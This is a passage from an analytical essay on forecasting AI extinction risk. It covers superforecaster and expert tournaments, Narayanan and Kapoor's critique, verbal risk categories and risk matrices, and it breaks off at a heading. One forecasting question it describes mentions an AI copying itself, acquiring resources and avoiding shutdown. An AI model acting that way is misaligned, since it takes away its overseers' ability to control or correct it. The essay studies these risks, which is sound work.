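Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their minds if it did or didn't happen. This gives a question's value of information, which depends on how far the answer is expected to move someone's estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 3% and the chance of some event at 10%. They would raise the risk to 12% if the event happened and lower it to 2% if it didn't. The average size of the change is:

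$$0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8\ \text{points}$$

If the event had only a 1% chance and would still raise the risk to 12%, the average change would be about 0.18 points. A question about a shocking event can therefore be a poor one if the event is very unlikely.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as popular questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, while the best question from the platforms scored 0.28%. This is weak evidence, because only eight people made the forecasts, often very quickly, and all of them were fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts seemed to find questions about advanced capabilities and alignment more informative than the superforecasters did.

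A question about limits on computing power scored just 0.13%, but the superforecasters may still have thought such limits would help. They may have thought governments were unlikely to adopt them. The limits could also lower the risk while being a sign that AI had turned out to be dangerous, as in the licensing example, so that news of them would barely change anyone's estimate.

To estimate a policy's effect with a tree, a forecaster has to ask how the policy changes the chance of an event along the way. If a law cut the chance of the event in the example from 10% to 5%, the risk of extinction would seem to fall from 3% to 2.5%:

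$$0.05 \times 12\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.5\%$$

But the calculation is right only if preventing the event also removes the associated danger. A law that stopped banks from letting AI systems freeze accounts could make the event much less likely without making the systems any easier to control.

Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete the three main tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell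 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, and their median estimate was 0.7%. A new trial can test part of that forecast, but a safeguard's effect on the risk would still depend on how much it reduced novices' success and whether that reduction would lead to fewer outbreaks.

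## The case against numbers, and whether categories escape it

Well-designed questions help only if forecasters have some evidence to answer them with. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasters of human extinction from AI have almost none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and as a possible help to companies, but object to governments using them. They argue that a government that restricts open releases of AI models, for example, disadvantages people who would benefit from them and owes those people reasons they could accept. A number alone isn't such a reason. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence before acting.

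Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster of extinction from AI cannot convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment backed by a good track record.

### No past cases and no tested theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Choosing the class takes judgment, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way, though most have rough precedents. No country had left the euro by 2015, but countries had withdrawn from other international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the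 main unknowns.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those about asteroids. The estimates also don't address loss of control.

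The 2022 tournament somewhat supports the point about past cases. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where good records existed, such as for how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

One reply is that governments have to guess anyway. Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing at the size of the benefits and harms. That guess affects the decision even if nobody states it. Grace treats the survey's figures as rough estimates that call for more analysis, not as numbers to act on directly.

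This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments can do without guesses, but it doesn't give people who lose out from a policy the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand. A stated number does make it easier to press for that justification. If a minister says the risk is 10%, critics can ask which assumptions lead to that figure and how much it falls without them.

### A gap that debate barely narrowed

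Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast privately at first, then worked in teams, with prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for the risk that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people:

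| By | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups had four months to persuade each other. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger says that the AI experts began at 6% for 2100 and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this narrowing, because news about AI may have changed people's minds during the tournament.

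Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially. They find it easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little chance of events proving them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

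Some participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who wrote hasty notes and could take more than a week to reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A second project, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, gave people better conditions for a debate. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from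 AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The two groups mostly agreed that AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. But they differed widely about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to resolve the disagreement, since learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

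The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. In effect, each side picked its own reference class, and no amount of data about AI could show which was right. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

They conclude that the numbers mainly show how much different groups worry about AI. But without the numbers, nobody would have known how far apart the groups were, or that they agreed on the arrival of powerful AI but differed by four centuries on when its consequences would follow. Both groups could truthfully have called extinction from AI by 2100 "unlikely but worth worrying about".

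### The hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't rely on track records to choose between forecasters who disagree about rare events. Suppose the true probabilities of a set of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F knows and reports each one exactly. Forecaster G does the same, but never gives a figure below 1%. G is the worse forecaster and could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better score?

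Let $\epsilon$ be G's lowest figure, here 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability is below $\epsilon$, which happens once in a hundred events. Even then, F's average advantage is small, roughly proportional to $\epsilon$ under the logarithmic score and to $\epsilon^2$ under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is on the order of $\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^3$ respectively.

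Luck makes a much bigger difference. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so after $N$ forecasts the gap between the averages varies by chance by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For F's advantage to stand out, this has to be smaller than $\epsilon^2$ or $\epsilon^3$. Ignoring constant factors, that requires

$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8 \ \text{(logarithmic)} \qquad\qquad N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^6} = 10^{12} \ \text{(Brier)}$$

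Detecting a habit of overstating tiny risks would take a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Nobody could make that many, so the habit would never show up in a track record.

The figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck comes from ordinary questions, on which the two are equally good but one happens to get easier outcomes. If both answered the same questions, their scores on 99% of them would be identical and cancel out. A rough calculation for the logarithmic score then gives about 100,000 forecasts instead of a hundred million. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, about 1,000 forecasts would be enough.

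Researchers can also test people without waiting for outcomes, by asking about risks of known frequency. Karger suggests this in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. When he asked Luisa Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Forecaster G would have to answer "1%", so a single question would reveal the problem.

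So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate how hard it is to detect someone who generally exaggerates small probabilities. Their other objection to track records is stronger. Skill at forecasting one kind of event doesn't imply skill at forecasting another, so someone who is good at estimating deaths from bee stings may be no better than anyone else at estimating extinction from AI. Even if humanity survives to 2100, we will learn little about whose estimate was better, because the odds will shift towards the superforecasters' 0.38% and away from the experts' 3% by a factor of only $0.9962/0.97 \approx 1.03$.

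Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range. They specify in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, although the median may be closer to what we'd normally call the forecaster's belief.

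But the mean is the right number to report. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 0.37%. If the forecaster faced many separate risks like this one and was right about the range, about 0.37% of them would happen, so an insurer who set premiums as if the risk were 0.1% would go bankrupt.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

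The tournament included near-term questions partly to test whether accurate forecasters had different views on extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters underestimated AI more. On average, they had given a 9.7% chance to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while the experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

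The typical participant did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a correlation, and more will resolve in 2030. For now, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, that we can't use track records to decide whose estimate to believe. They also make a less important claim, that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the forecasting specialists' to the AI experts', because forecasting specialists did better than subject experts in earlier research. The results here count against that claim, since the two groups were equally accurate overall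 and the experts did better on AI.

The institute could find this out only because participants gave numbers. A superforecaster who had called an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 "fairly unlikely" could now say that unlikely things sometimes happen. Someone who had said 2.3% could say the same, but the low figure counts against them, and several such surprises in a row would be hard to attribute to chance.

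People can also follow small changes in a number. On Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021. It reached 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that would have fitted any of the three figures. Extinction from AI is a harder case because forecasters have no sign as clear as troops gathering at a border.

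### Two percent or one in thirty million

Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how researchers ask for them. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked people to complete "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

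Both the format and the examples changed, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris about a later test in which researchers removed the least likely examples. Several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have been copying an example, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name".

The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's figure for extinction from all causes is about 650 times lower. If the superforecasters are roughly right about natural causes, the "1-in-X" answers are far too low, even with no risk from AI.

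Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups might be swayed less, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and many of the experts already had firm views. But a shift one-thousandth the size of the public's would still change their answers by a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

The experiment also suggests another way to read Grace's survey of AI researchers. Among the 2,778 who answered in 2023, the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was 5% on most versions of the question. AI Impacts reports that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace reasonably uses this as evidence that worried researchers didn't push up the result by being more likely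 to respond. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as the whole group, 5% may just be what people write when they mean "small, but not zero".

This is the best evidence against taking such numbers literally, but it is weaker evidence for using words than it may seem. Perhaps the public believed all along that extinction from AI was "extremely unlikely but possible", and translated that belief badly into both percentages and odds (a commenter under the tournament's announcement suggested something similar). A survey that asked for words would then have recorded people's real view and got the same answer both times. But the answers would match only because the phrase fits both 2% and 1 in 30 million, and a government would probably want to respond very differently to those two risks.

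### Saying how easily an estimate would move

A forecaster who says "3%" may seem to claim more knowledge than they have. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis recommends giving a precise number and saying separately how easily it would change, rather than making the estimate vaguer.

Two forecasters can both say 3% when one has studied the subject for years and the other has spent an afternoon on it. The first might expect another month of research to move the estimate by at most half a percentage point, while the second might not be surprised if it moved to 0.5% or 10%. Giving a range such as "0.5% to 10%" is less clear than saying how far research might move the estimate, because the range may mean either that the forecaster expects to learn more soon or that they expect nobody ever will.

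The sceptics in the 2023 project show what such a report could look like. One short-term question was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For the figures to fit together, their estimate without such a finding has to be about 0.09%:

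$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times 0.091\% \approx 0.1\%$$

A sceptic could therefore report "0.1%, which would rise tenfold after a finding that I consider very unlikely". Someone who disagrees would then know what evidence to look for. A forecaster could do the same for a policy effect, saying that the licensing rule would lower the risk by one percentage point, but that they'd cut this estimate to a tenth of a point if early inspections showed companies hiding their training runs.

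This deals with the complaint about false precision, but it can't create evidence. It also relies on people knowing how they would change their minds, which the epidemic surveys gave some reason to doubt.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser separate three things that people often combine under "confidence": how good the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information would change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this scheme and argue that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two. Describing confidence with a single word such as "low" wouldn't show a reader which of the three was the problem.

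### "Mild reduction" and the same objections

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would still apply if forecasters gave up numbers and rated each policy on the five-step scale from "substantial reduction" to "substantial increase".

No past policy has changed existential risk by a known amount, so a forecast of "mild reduction" has no better reference class than one of "from 4% to 3%". Records of licensing in other industries may suggest whether a licensing rule would prevent accidents, but they are just as useful to forecasters who use numbers. Forecasters also have no tested theory for deciding where "mild" ends and "substantial" begins.

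Verbal categories make the disagreement harder to see but don't reduce it. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a worried expert who puts it at 20% both called the same relative cut a "mild reduction", a survey would show agreement, even though the expert expects a reduction more than 160 times larger in percentage points.

Categories are even harder to score. A hundred million ordinary forecasts might be enough to expose forecaster G, but no number of "mild reduction" answers could expose anyone, because the phrase assigns no probability to any observable event. Defining each category as a range of policy effects wouldn't solve this, since people can't see the world both with and without the policy. If Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues are right that people reason less carefully when events can't prove them wrong, people answering in categories have even less reason to take care, since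 their answers can never turn out wrong.

A category also doesn't justify a policy to the people it burdens. A minister who tells software developers that they can't release a model because experts expect "a mild reduction in existential risk" gives them no more of a reason than one who quotes a percentage. In either case, the developers would want to hear how the restriction is supposed to prevent a catastrophe.

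Categories do avoid two of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries. One is that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all future lives, and then multiply that loss by a small probability. Any probability above zero then seems to justify drastic measures. Nobody can multiply by "mild reduction", but this also rules out modest calculations, such as whether a rule is worth its cost if only people alive today count.

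The other worry is that experts turn vague feelings into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of disaster at about 15%. They consider that roughly a thousand times too high for an optimist. Using only words would avoid these conversions. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, listeners would have assumed she meant roughly what they would mean by the word, and the misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed.

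Some evidence suggests that people can rank priorities without agreeing on probabilities. The tournament's participants said how they would divide extra money and researchers among risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on every question except one, where the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. So the groups agreed on where more effort should go despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. They were ranking causes, not policies, and their agreement doesn't show that either group was right, but it suggests that some judgments are more stable than the numbers behind them.

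### Arguing about direction without a baseline

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast a policy effect using a direction and a probability word. They write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", and leave the argument for a later essay. They also recommend policies that would help on balance "even if the risk is negligible".

A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's unclear how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader adds that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do want policies that fit a range of estimates, but the condition they spell out covers only low estimates. A costly safeguard could fail that condition and still be the best choice if the risk is 10%.

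Another reader argues that probabilities are useless here because AI risk has no clear baseline. We can imagine the risk from asteroids with nobody trying to deflect them, but there is no natural version of AI without safety work, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. This is a good objection to a headline estimate of extinction risk that doesn't say what people will do to prevent it. It is a weaker objection to an estimate of a policy's effect, which compares the world with a particular rule to the world without it, because both worlds can include companies' ordinary safety work.

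The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and of change categories, is that people can often work out the direction of an effect without knowing the baseline. We can know that a seat belt makes a driver safer without knowing how often drivers crash. For AI, let $a$ be the chance that someone builds a system capable of causing extinction, $b$ the chance that such a system does so, and $c$ the risk from routes that don't involve such a system:

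$$\text{risk} = a \times b + c$$

The expert who put $a$ at 30% and the superforecaster who put it at 3.8% could therefore agree about a safety requirement that lowers only $b$. They need a reason to think the requirement makes such systems safer, and engineers can test parts of that claim.

The defence fails when a policy has effects in both directions. Suppose the requirement lowers $b$ from 10% to 5% but raises $c$ by half a percentage point, perhaps because only a few powerful companies can afford to comply. (The figures are invented.) For the two forecasters, the effects are:

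$$30\% \times (-5\%) + 0.5\% = -1\ \text{point} \qquad\qquad 3.8\% \times (-5\%) + 0.5\% = +0.31\ \text{points}$$

The first should answer "reduction" and the second "increase", although they disagree only about $a$. Here even the direction depends on the baseline, and a forecaster who gives only a category has still relied on an unstated estimate of $a$.

Restrictions on AI development are probably a case like this. Their supporters expect them to delay or prevent dangerous systems, which would lower $a$. To conclude that restrictions increase the risk overall, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show either that restrictions don't delay such systems at all, or that the harm restrictions do elsewhere is larger than the benefit. The second argument requires at least a rough estimate of both the harm and the benefit.

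## Which decisions ordinal judgments can support

A minister who has only verbal categories for changes in risk can still make some decisions safely. Suppose an expert rates a proposed rule as a "mild increase" in existential risk, and the rule has no benefits. The minister should reject it whether the increase is 0.01 percentage points or 1 percentage point.

Even this simple inference holds only if the category describes the average effect, not the most likely one, the expert compares the rule with what the government would otherwise do, and the minister is considering the rule on its own. For example, making AI companies share reports of near-accidents might raise the risk if the reports leaked, but lower it if the government also tightened security.

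Categories can also settle a choice between two policies that cost the same. A "substantial reduction" beats a "mild reduction" whatever the numbers are, provided that the categories don't overlap, the policies have no other important effects and both ratings refer to the same baseline. The baselines will differ if the scale measures relative changes and the policies address different dangers. Halving a 0.1% risk from nuclear war removes 0.05 percentage points, while a "mild" cut of a tenth in a 3% risk from AI removes 0.3 points. (These figures, like the others in this section's policy examples, are invented.)

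Ordinal judgments can support a choice between policies with different costs if the more effective policy is also cheaper. If policy A offers a substantial reduction in risk for $2 billion and policy B a mild one for $3 billion, a minister can discard B. But if policy C offers a mild reduction for $1 billion, the minister can't tell from the categories alone whether A is worth the extra $1 billion.

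The minister can rely on a ranking that all the experts share. If every expert puts A in a better category than B, and each applies the same standard to both policies, they all expect A to do more, even if they disagree about the baseline and about where "mild" ends. If some experts prefer B, the minister needs to know how large they all think the difference is.

### Two mild policies against one substantial one

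Let "mild" mean a relative cut of 1–20% and "substantial" a cut of 20–60%. A government can afford either two mild policies or one substantial one. If each mild policy removes 15% of whatever risk the other leaves, together they remove

$$1 - (1-0.15)^2 \approx 28\%$$

Whether that beats the substantial policy depends on where each policy falls within its category:

| Each mild cut | Both mild policies | The substantial policy | Lower risk |
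|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% cut (4% to 2.9%) | 22% cut (4% to 3.1%) | Two mild policies |
| 5% | 10% cut (4% to 3.6%) | 50% cut (4% to 2%) | One substantial policy |

The labels are the same in both rows, but the ranking reverses. Two mild policies can together remove from 2% to 36% of the risk, which overlaps with the range for one substantial policy. A little more information would sometimes be enough to rank them. For example, if neither mild policy cuts the risk by more than 10%, the pair removes less than 20%, so the substantial policy removes more.

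Even exact figures for each policy wouldn't show which option reduces risk more if nobody knew how the policies interact. Suppose both mild policies block the same route to catastrophe, which accounts for 15% of the risk. The second policy then adds nothing, and the pair cuts risk by only 15%, which is less than a cut of 22%. If they block separate routes that each account for 15%, the pair cuts risk by 30%. Experts who rate policies one at a time don't provide this information, so the government has to ask about the combination.

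### What an average of codes assumes

Averaging category codes assumes equal steps between categories, which is why the ranking depended on the coding in the earlier example of three experts rating two rules. With the ranges above, the steps are very unequal, since the midpoint of "mild" is a cut of 10.5% and the midpoint of "substantial" is 40%.

Suppose four experts all answer "mild reduction", and then one switches to "substantial reduction" and another to "little or no change". If the categories are coded as equally spaced numbers, the mean code stays the same, but the experts' average expected cut rises from 10.5% to about 15%.

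Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people would never multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact" but readily multiply the numbers assigned to them. The numbers only stand in for the labels, so their product has no clear meaning.

Arithmetic on codes can make sense if the steps are designed for it. Car engineers add up ranks for how severe a hazard is, how often drivers encounter it and how easily they can control it. Krisper describes these scales as logarithmic. If each step multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, adding the ranks would amount to multiplying the quantities. But a scale of policy effects can't have steps like this throughout, because repeatedly dividing a 10% cut in risk by a fixed factor never reaches zero or an increase.

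A survey team can avoid the problem by publishing how many experts chose each category. Readers can then assign their own values to the categories and see whether the ranking of policies changes.

### Risk matrices

Engineers and public bodies have long used risk matrices to make decisions with ordinal scales. A risk matrix is a grid with categories of probability along one side and categories of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that organisations used these matrices in work as varied as terrorism risk analysis and highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

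Krisper retells one of Cox's cases, which compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent". A one-ounce spill is "negligible", which leads to a MEDIUM rating, while a ten-pound spill is "marginal" or "critical", which leads to a HIGH rating. But the small spills add up to

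$$1 \times 5 \times 24 \times 7 = 840\ \text{ounces} = 52.5\ \text{pounds a week}$$

The leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel. This mistake occurs because "frequent" has no upper limit, so spilling fuel 840 times a week counts the same as spilling it once.

Matrices can do even worse when severe events tend to be rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain an example Cox built to show this. Probability and severity are each classed as low or high. The matrix rates a hazard LOW if both are low, HIGH if both are high, and MEDIUM otherwise. Risk is probability times severity.

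Suppose probability and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and the two scores add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated MEDIUM, and its risk (probability times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated LOW, but its risk is 0.14. Every LOW hazard in this example is a larger risk than every MEDIUM one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than ranking them by these ratings.

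No choice of ratings can remove the problem entirely. As Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight sides. Cox therefore set modest requirements, the main one being that every hazard in the top category should be a larger risk than every hazard in the bottom one. Small changes also shouldn't move a hazard from the bottom category straight to the top, and the top and bottom ratings should be consistent for hazards of equal risk.

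Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these requirements. The cells for the lowest probability or the lowest severity are green, the cell for the highest of both is red, and the rest are yellow. If the probability scale has three equal steps, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI both fall in the lowest row, where every cell is green. The matrix would therefore class human extinction as a low risk on either estimate, despite its severity.

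The military standard avoids that result by rating an "improbable" catastrophe MEDIUM, the same as a "frequent" but negligible harm. It rates a catastrophe HIGH at every other probability level, from "remote" to "frequent", so a policy that made a catastrophe remote instead of frequent would not change its rating.

### What users of matrices reply

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for misleading ratings were present. The matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, but it separated the others poorly, since risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000.

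A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four made-up hazards that fitted the general pattern. Two of these got a medium rating with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a common virus with an estimated risk of 10 got a low rating. The absence of reversals in the real data is only mildly reassuring, because few of the infections were serious enough overall to get more than a low rating. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should still use matrices, but to inform decisions rather than to make them.

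Practitioners also defend matrices as a way to organise a discussion. Talbot (2018), who advises on risk, says the discussion can be more useful than the rating, and a matrix helps keep a workshop on track and focused on the biggest risks. He agrees with most of what Cox writes, but objects that studying a badly defined matrix without its inputs is like studying a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug. In a comment under the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who works on crewed spaceflight, says that his programme defines all five levels of each scale in specific engineering terms.

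Better definitions would make labels less ambiguous, but they can't make straight-sided cells follow a curve. Many matrices also fail to meet requirements that they could meet. *Risk management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, covers a review of oil-industry papers, most of which coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends a more limited use of matrices, as a screening tool to help decide which issues to treat first and which need no further attention for now. A government could screen policies in a similar way with change categories, setting aside those that experts expect to raise the risk and then asking for numbers on the most promising ones. But it should be careful about discarding policies in the middle category, because a tiny cut in existential risk can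 still be worth a lot. Screening also can't show how many small effects are worth one large one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on this limitation of matrices, which is that no particular number of low risks counts as a medium risk.

### Adding up and multiplying words

People who combine expert judgments often receive them in words. An official might need to average several experts' probabilities for the same event, or multiply the probabilities of several steps that all have to happen. But nobody teaches people how to do arithmetic with words, as Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*.

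People seem to combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. According to a study quoted in MetaFilter's *Numbers average up but words pile on* (2019), someone who sees two websites give a 60% chance that air fares will rise usually concludes that the chance is 60%. If both websites say that a rise is "likely", the same person tends to conclude that it is "very likely".

Becoming more confident after seeing two matching forecasts can be correct. Suppose a rise and a fall seem equally likely at first, and each website then reaches 60% from separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both websites use the same data, the combined forecast should stay at 60%. The right conclusion depends on where the forecasts came from, so it should be the same whether they are expressed in numbers or words.

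Officials might make a similar mistake with change categories, though the study didn't test this. If five experts each rate the same policy as a "mild reduction", they are giving five estimates of one effect, and their agreement is no reason to expect a substantial reduction. But five policies that each have a mild effect might well have a substantial effect together.

Multiplication makes imprecise words even less precise. Dhami and Mandel warn that giving words numerical ranges doesn't remove their imprecision. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each "very unlikely" given the ones before it. Under the US intelligence list, the phrase means 5–20%, so the probability of all three is between

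$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

The probability of each step has a fourfold range, but the probability of the result has a 64-fold range. A policy that halved the probability of one step would also halve the result's probability, a change that would be hard to detect within so wide a range.

### A probability for each category

An expert who thinks in categories can still provide numbers by giving a probability for each one. Suppose an expert gives the licensing rule a 15% chance of a substantial reduction, a 45% chance of a mild one, a 25% chance of little or no change, a 10% chance of a mild increase and a 5% chance of a substantial one. To calculate an expected effect, an analyst has to assign a value to each category. If a mild change is 10% of the baseline and a substantial one is 40%, the expected change is

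$$0.15(-40) + 0.45(-10) + 0.25(0) + 0.10(10) + 0.05(40) = -7.5\%$$

With a baseline of 4%, that is a fall of 0.3 percentage points. The analyst should then try other values:

| Mild change | Substantial reduction | Substantial increase | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40% | −7.5% |
| 1% | 20% | 20% | −2.35% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | −13% |
| 10% | 40% | 200% | +0.5% |

The lowest and highest values in the two ranges give answers that differ by a factor of more than five, though both are reductions. The last row is more worrying because the rule raises the risk on average if a "substantial increase" means that the risk triples. This can happen because an increase, unlike a reduction, can exceed 100%. The expert gave that category only a 5% chance, but whether the rule helps on average depends on how large the increase would be. An analyst should therefore ask how bad a substantial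 increase might be before refining the estimate of a mild reduction.

An analyst can compare some policies without assigning values to the categories. Suppose a second policy has the same chances of an increase in risk as the licensing rule, but a 10% chance of a substantial reduction, a 40% chance of a mild one, and a 35% chance of little or no change. The licensing rule has a higher chance of a substantial reduction (15% against 10%) and of at least a mild one (60% against 50%), so its expected effect is better under any values that follow the order of the categories and apply equally to both policies.

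### The smallest reduction worth paying for

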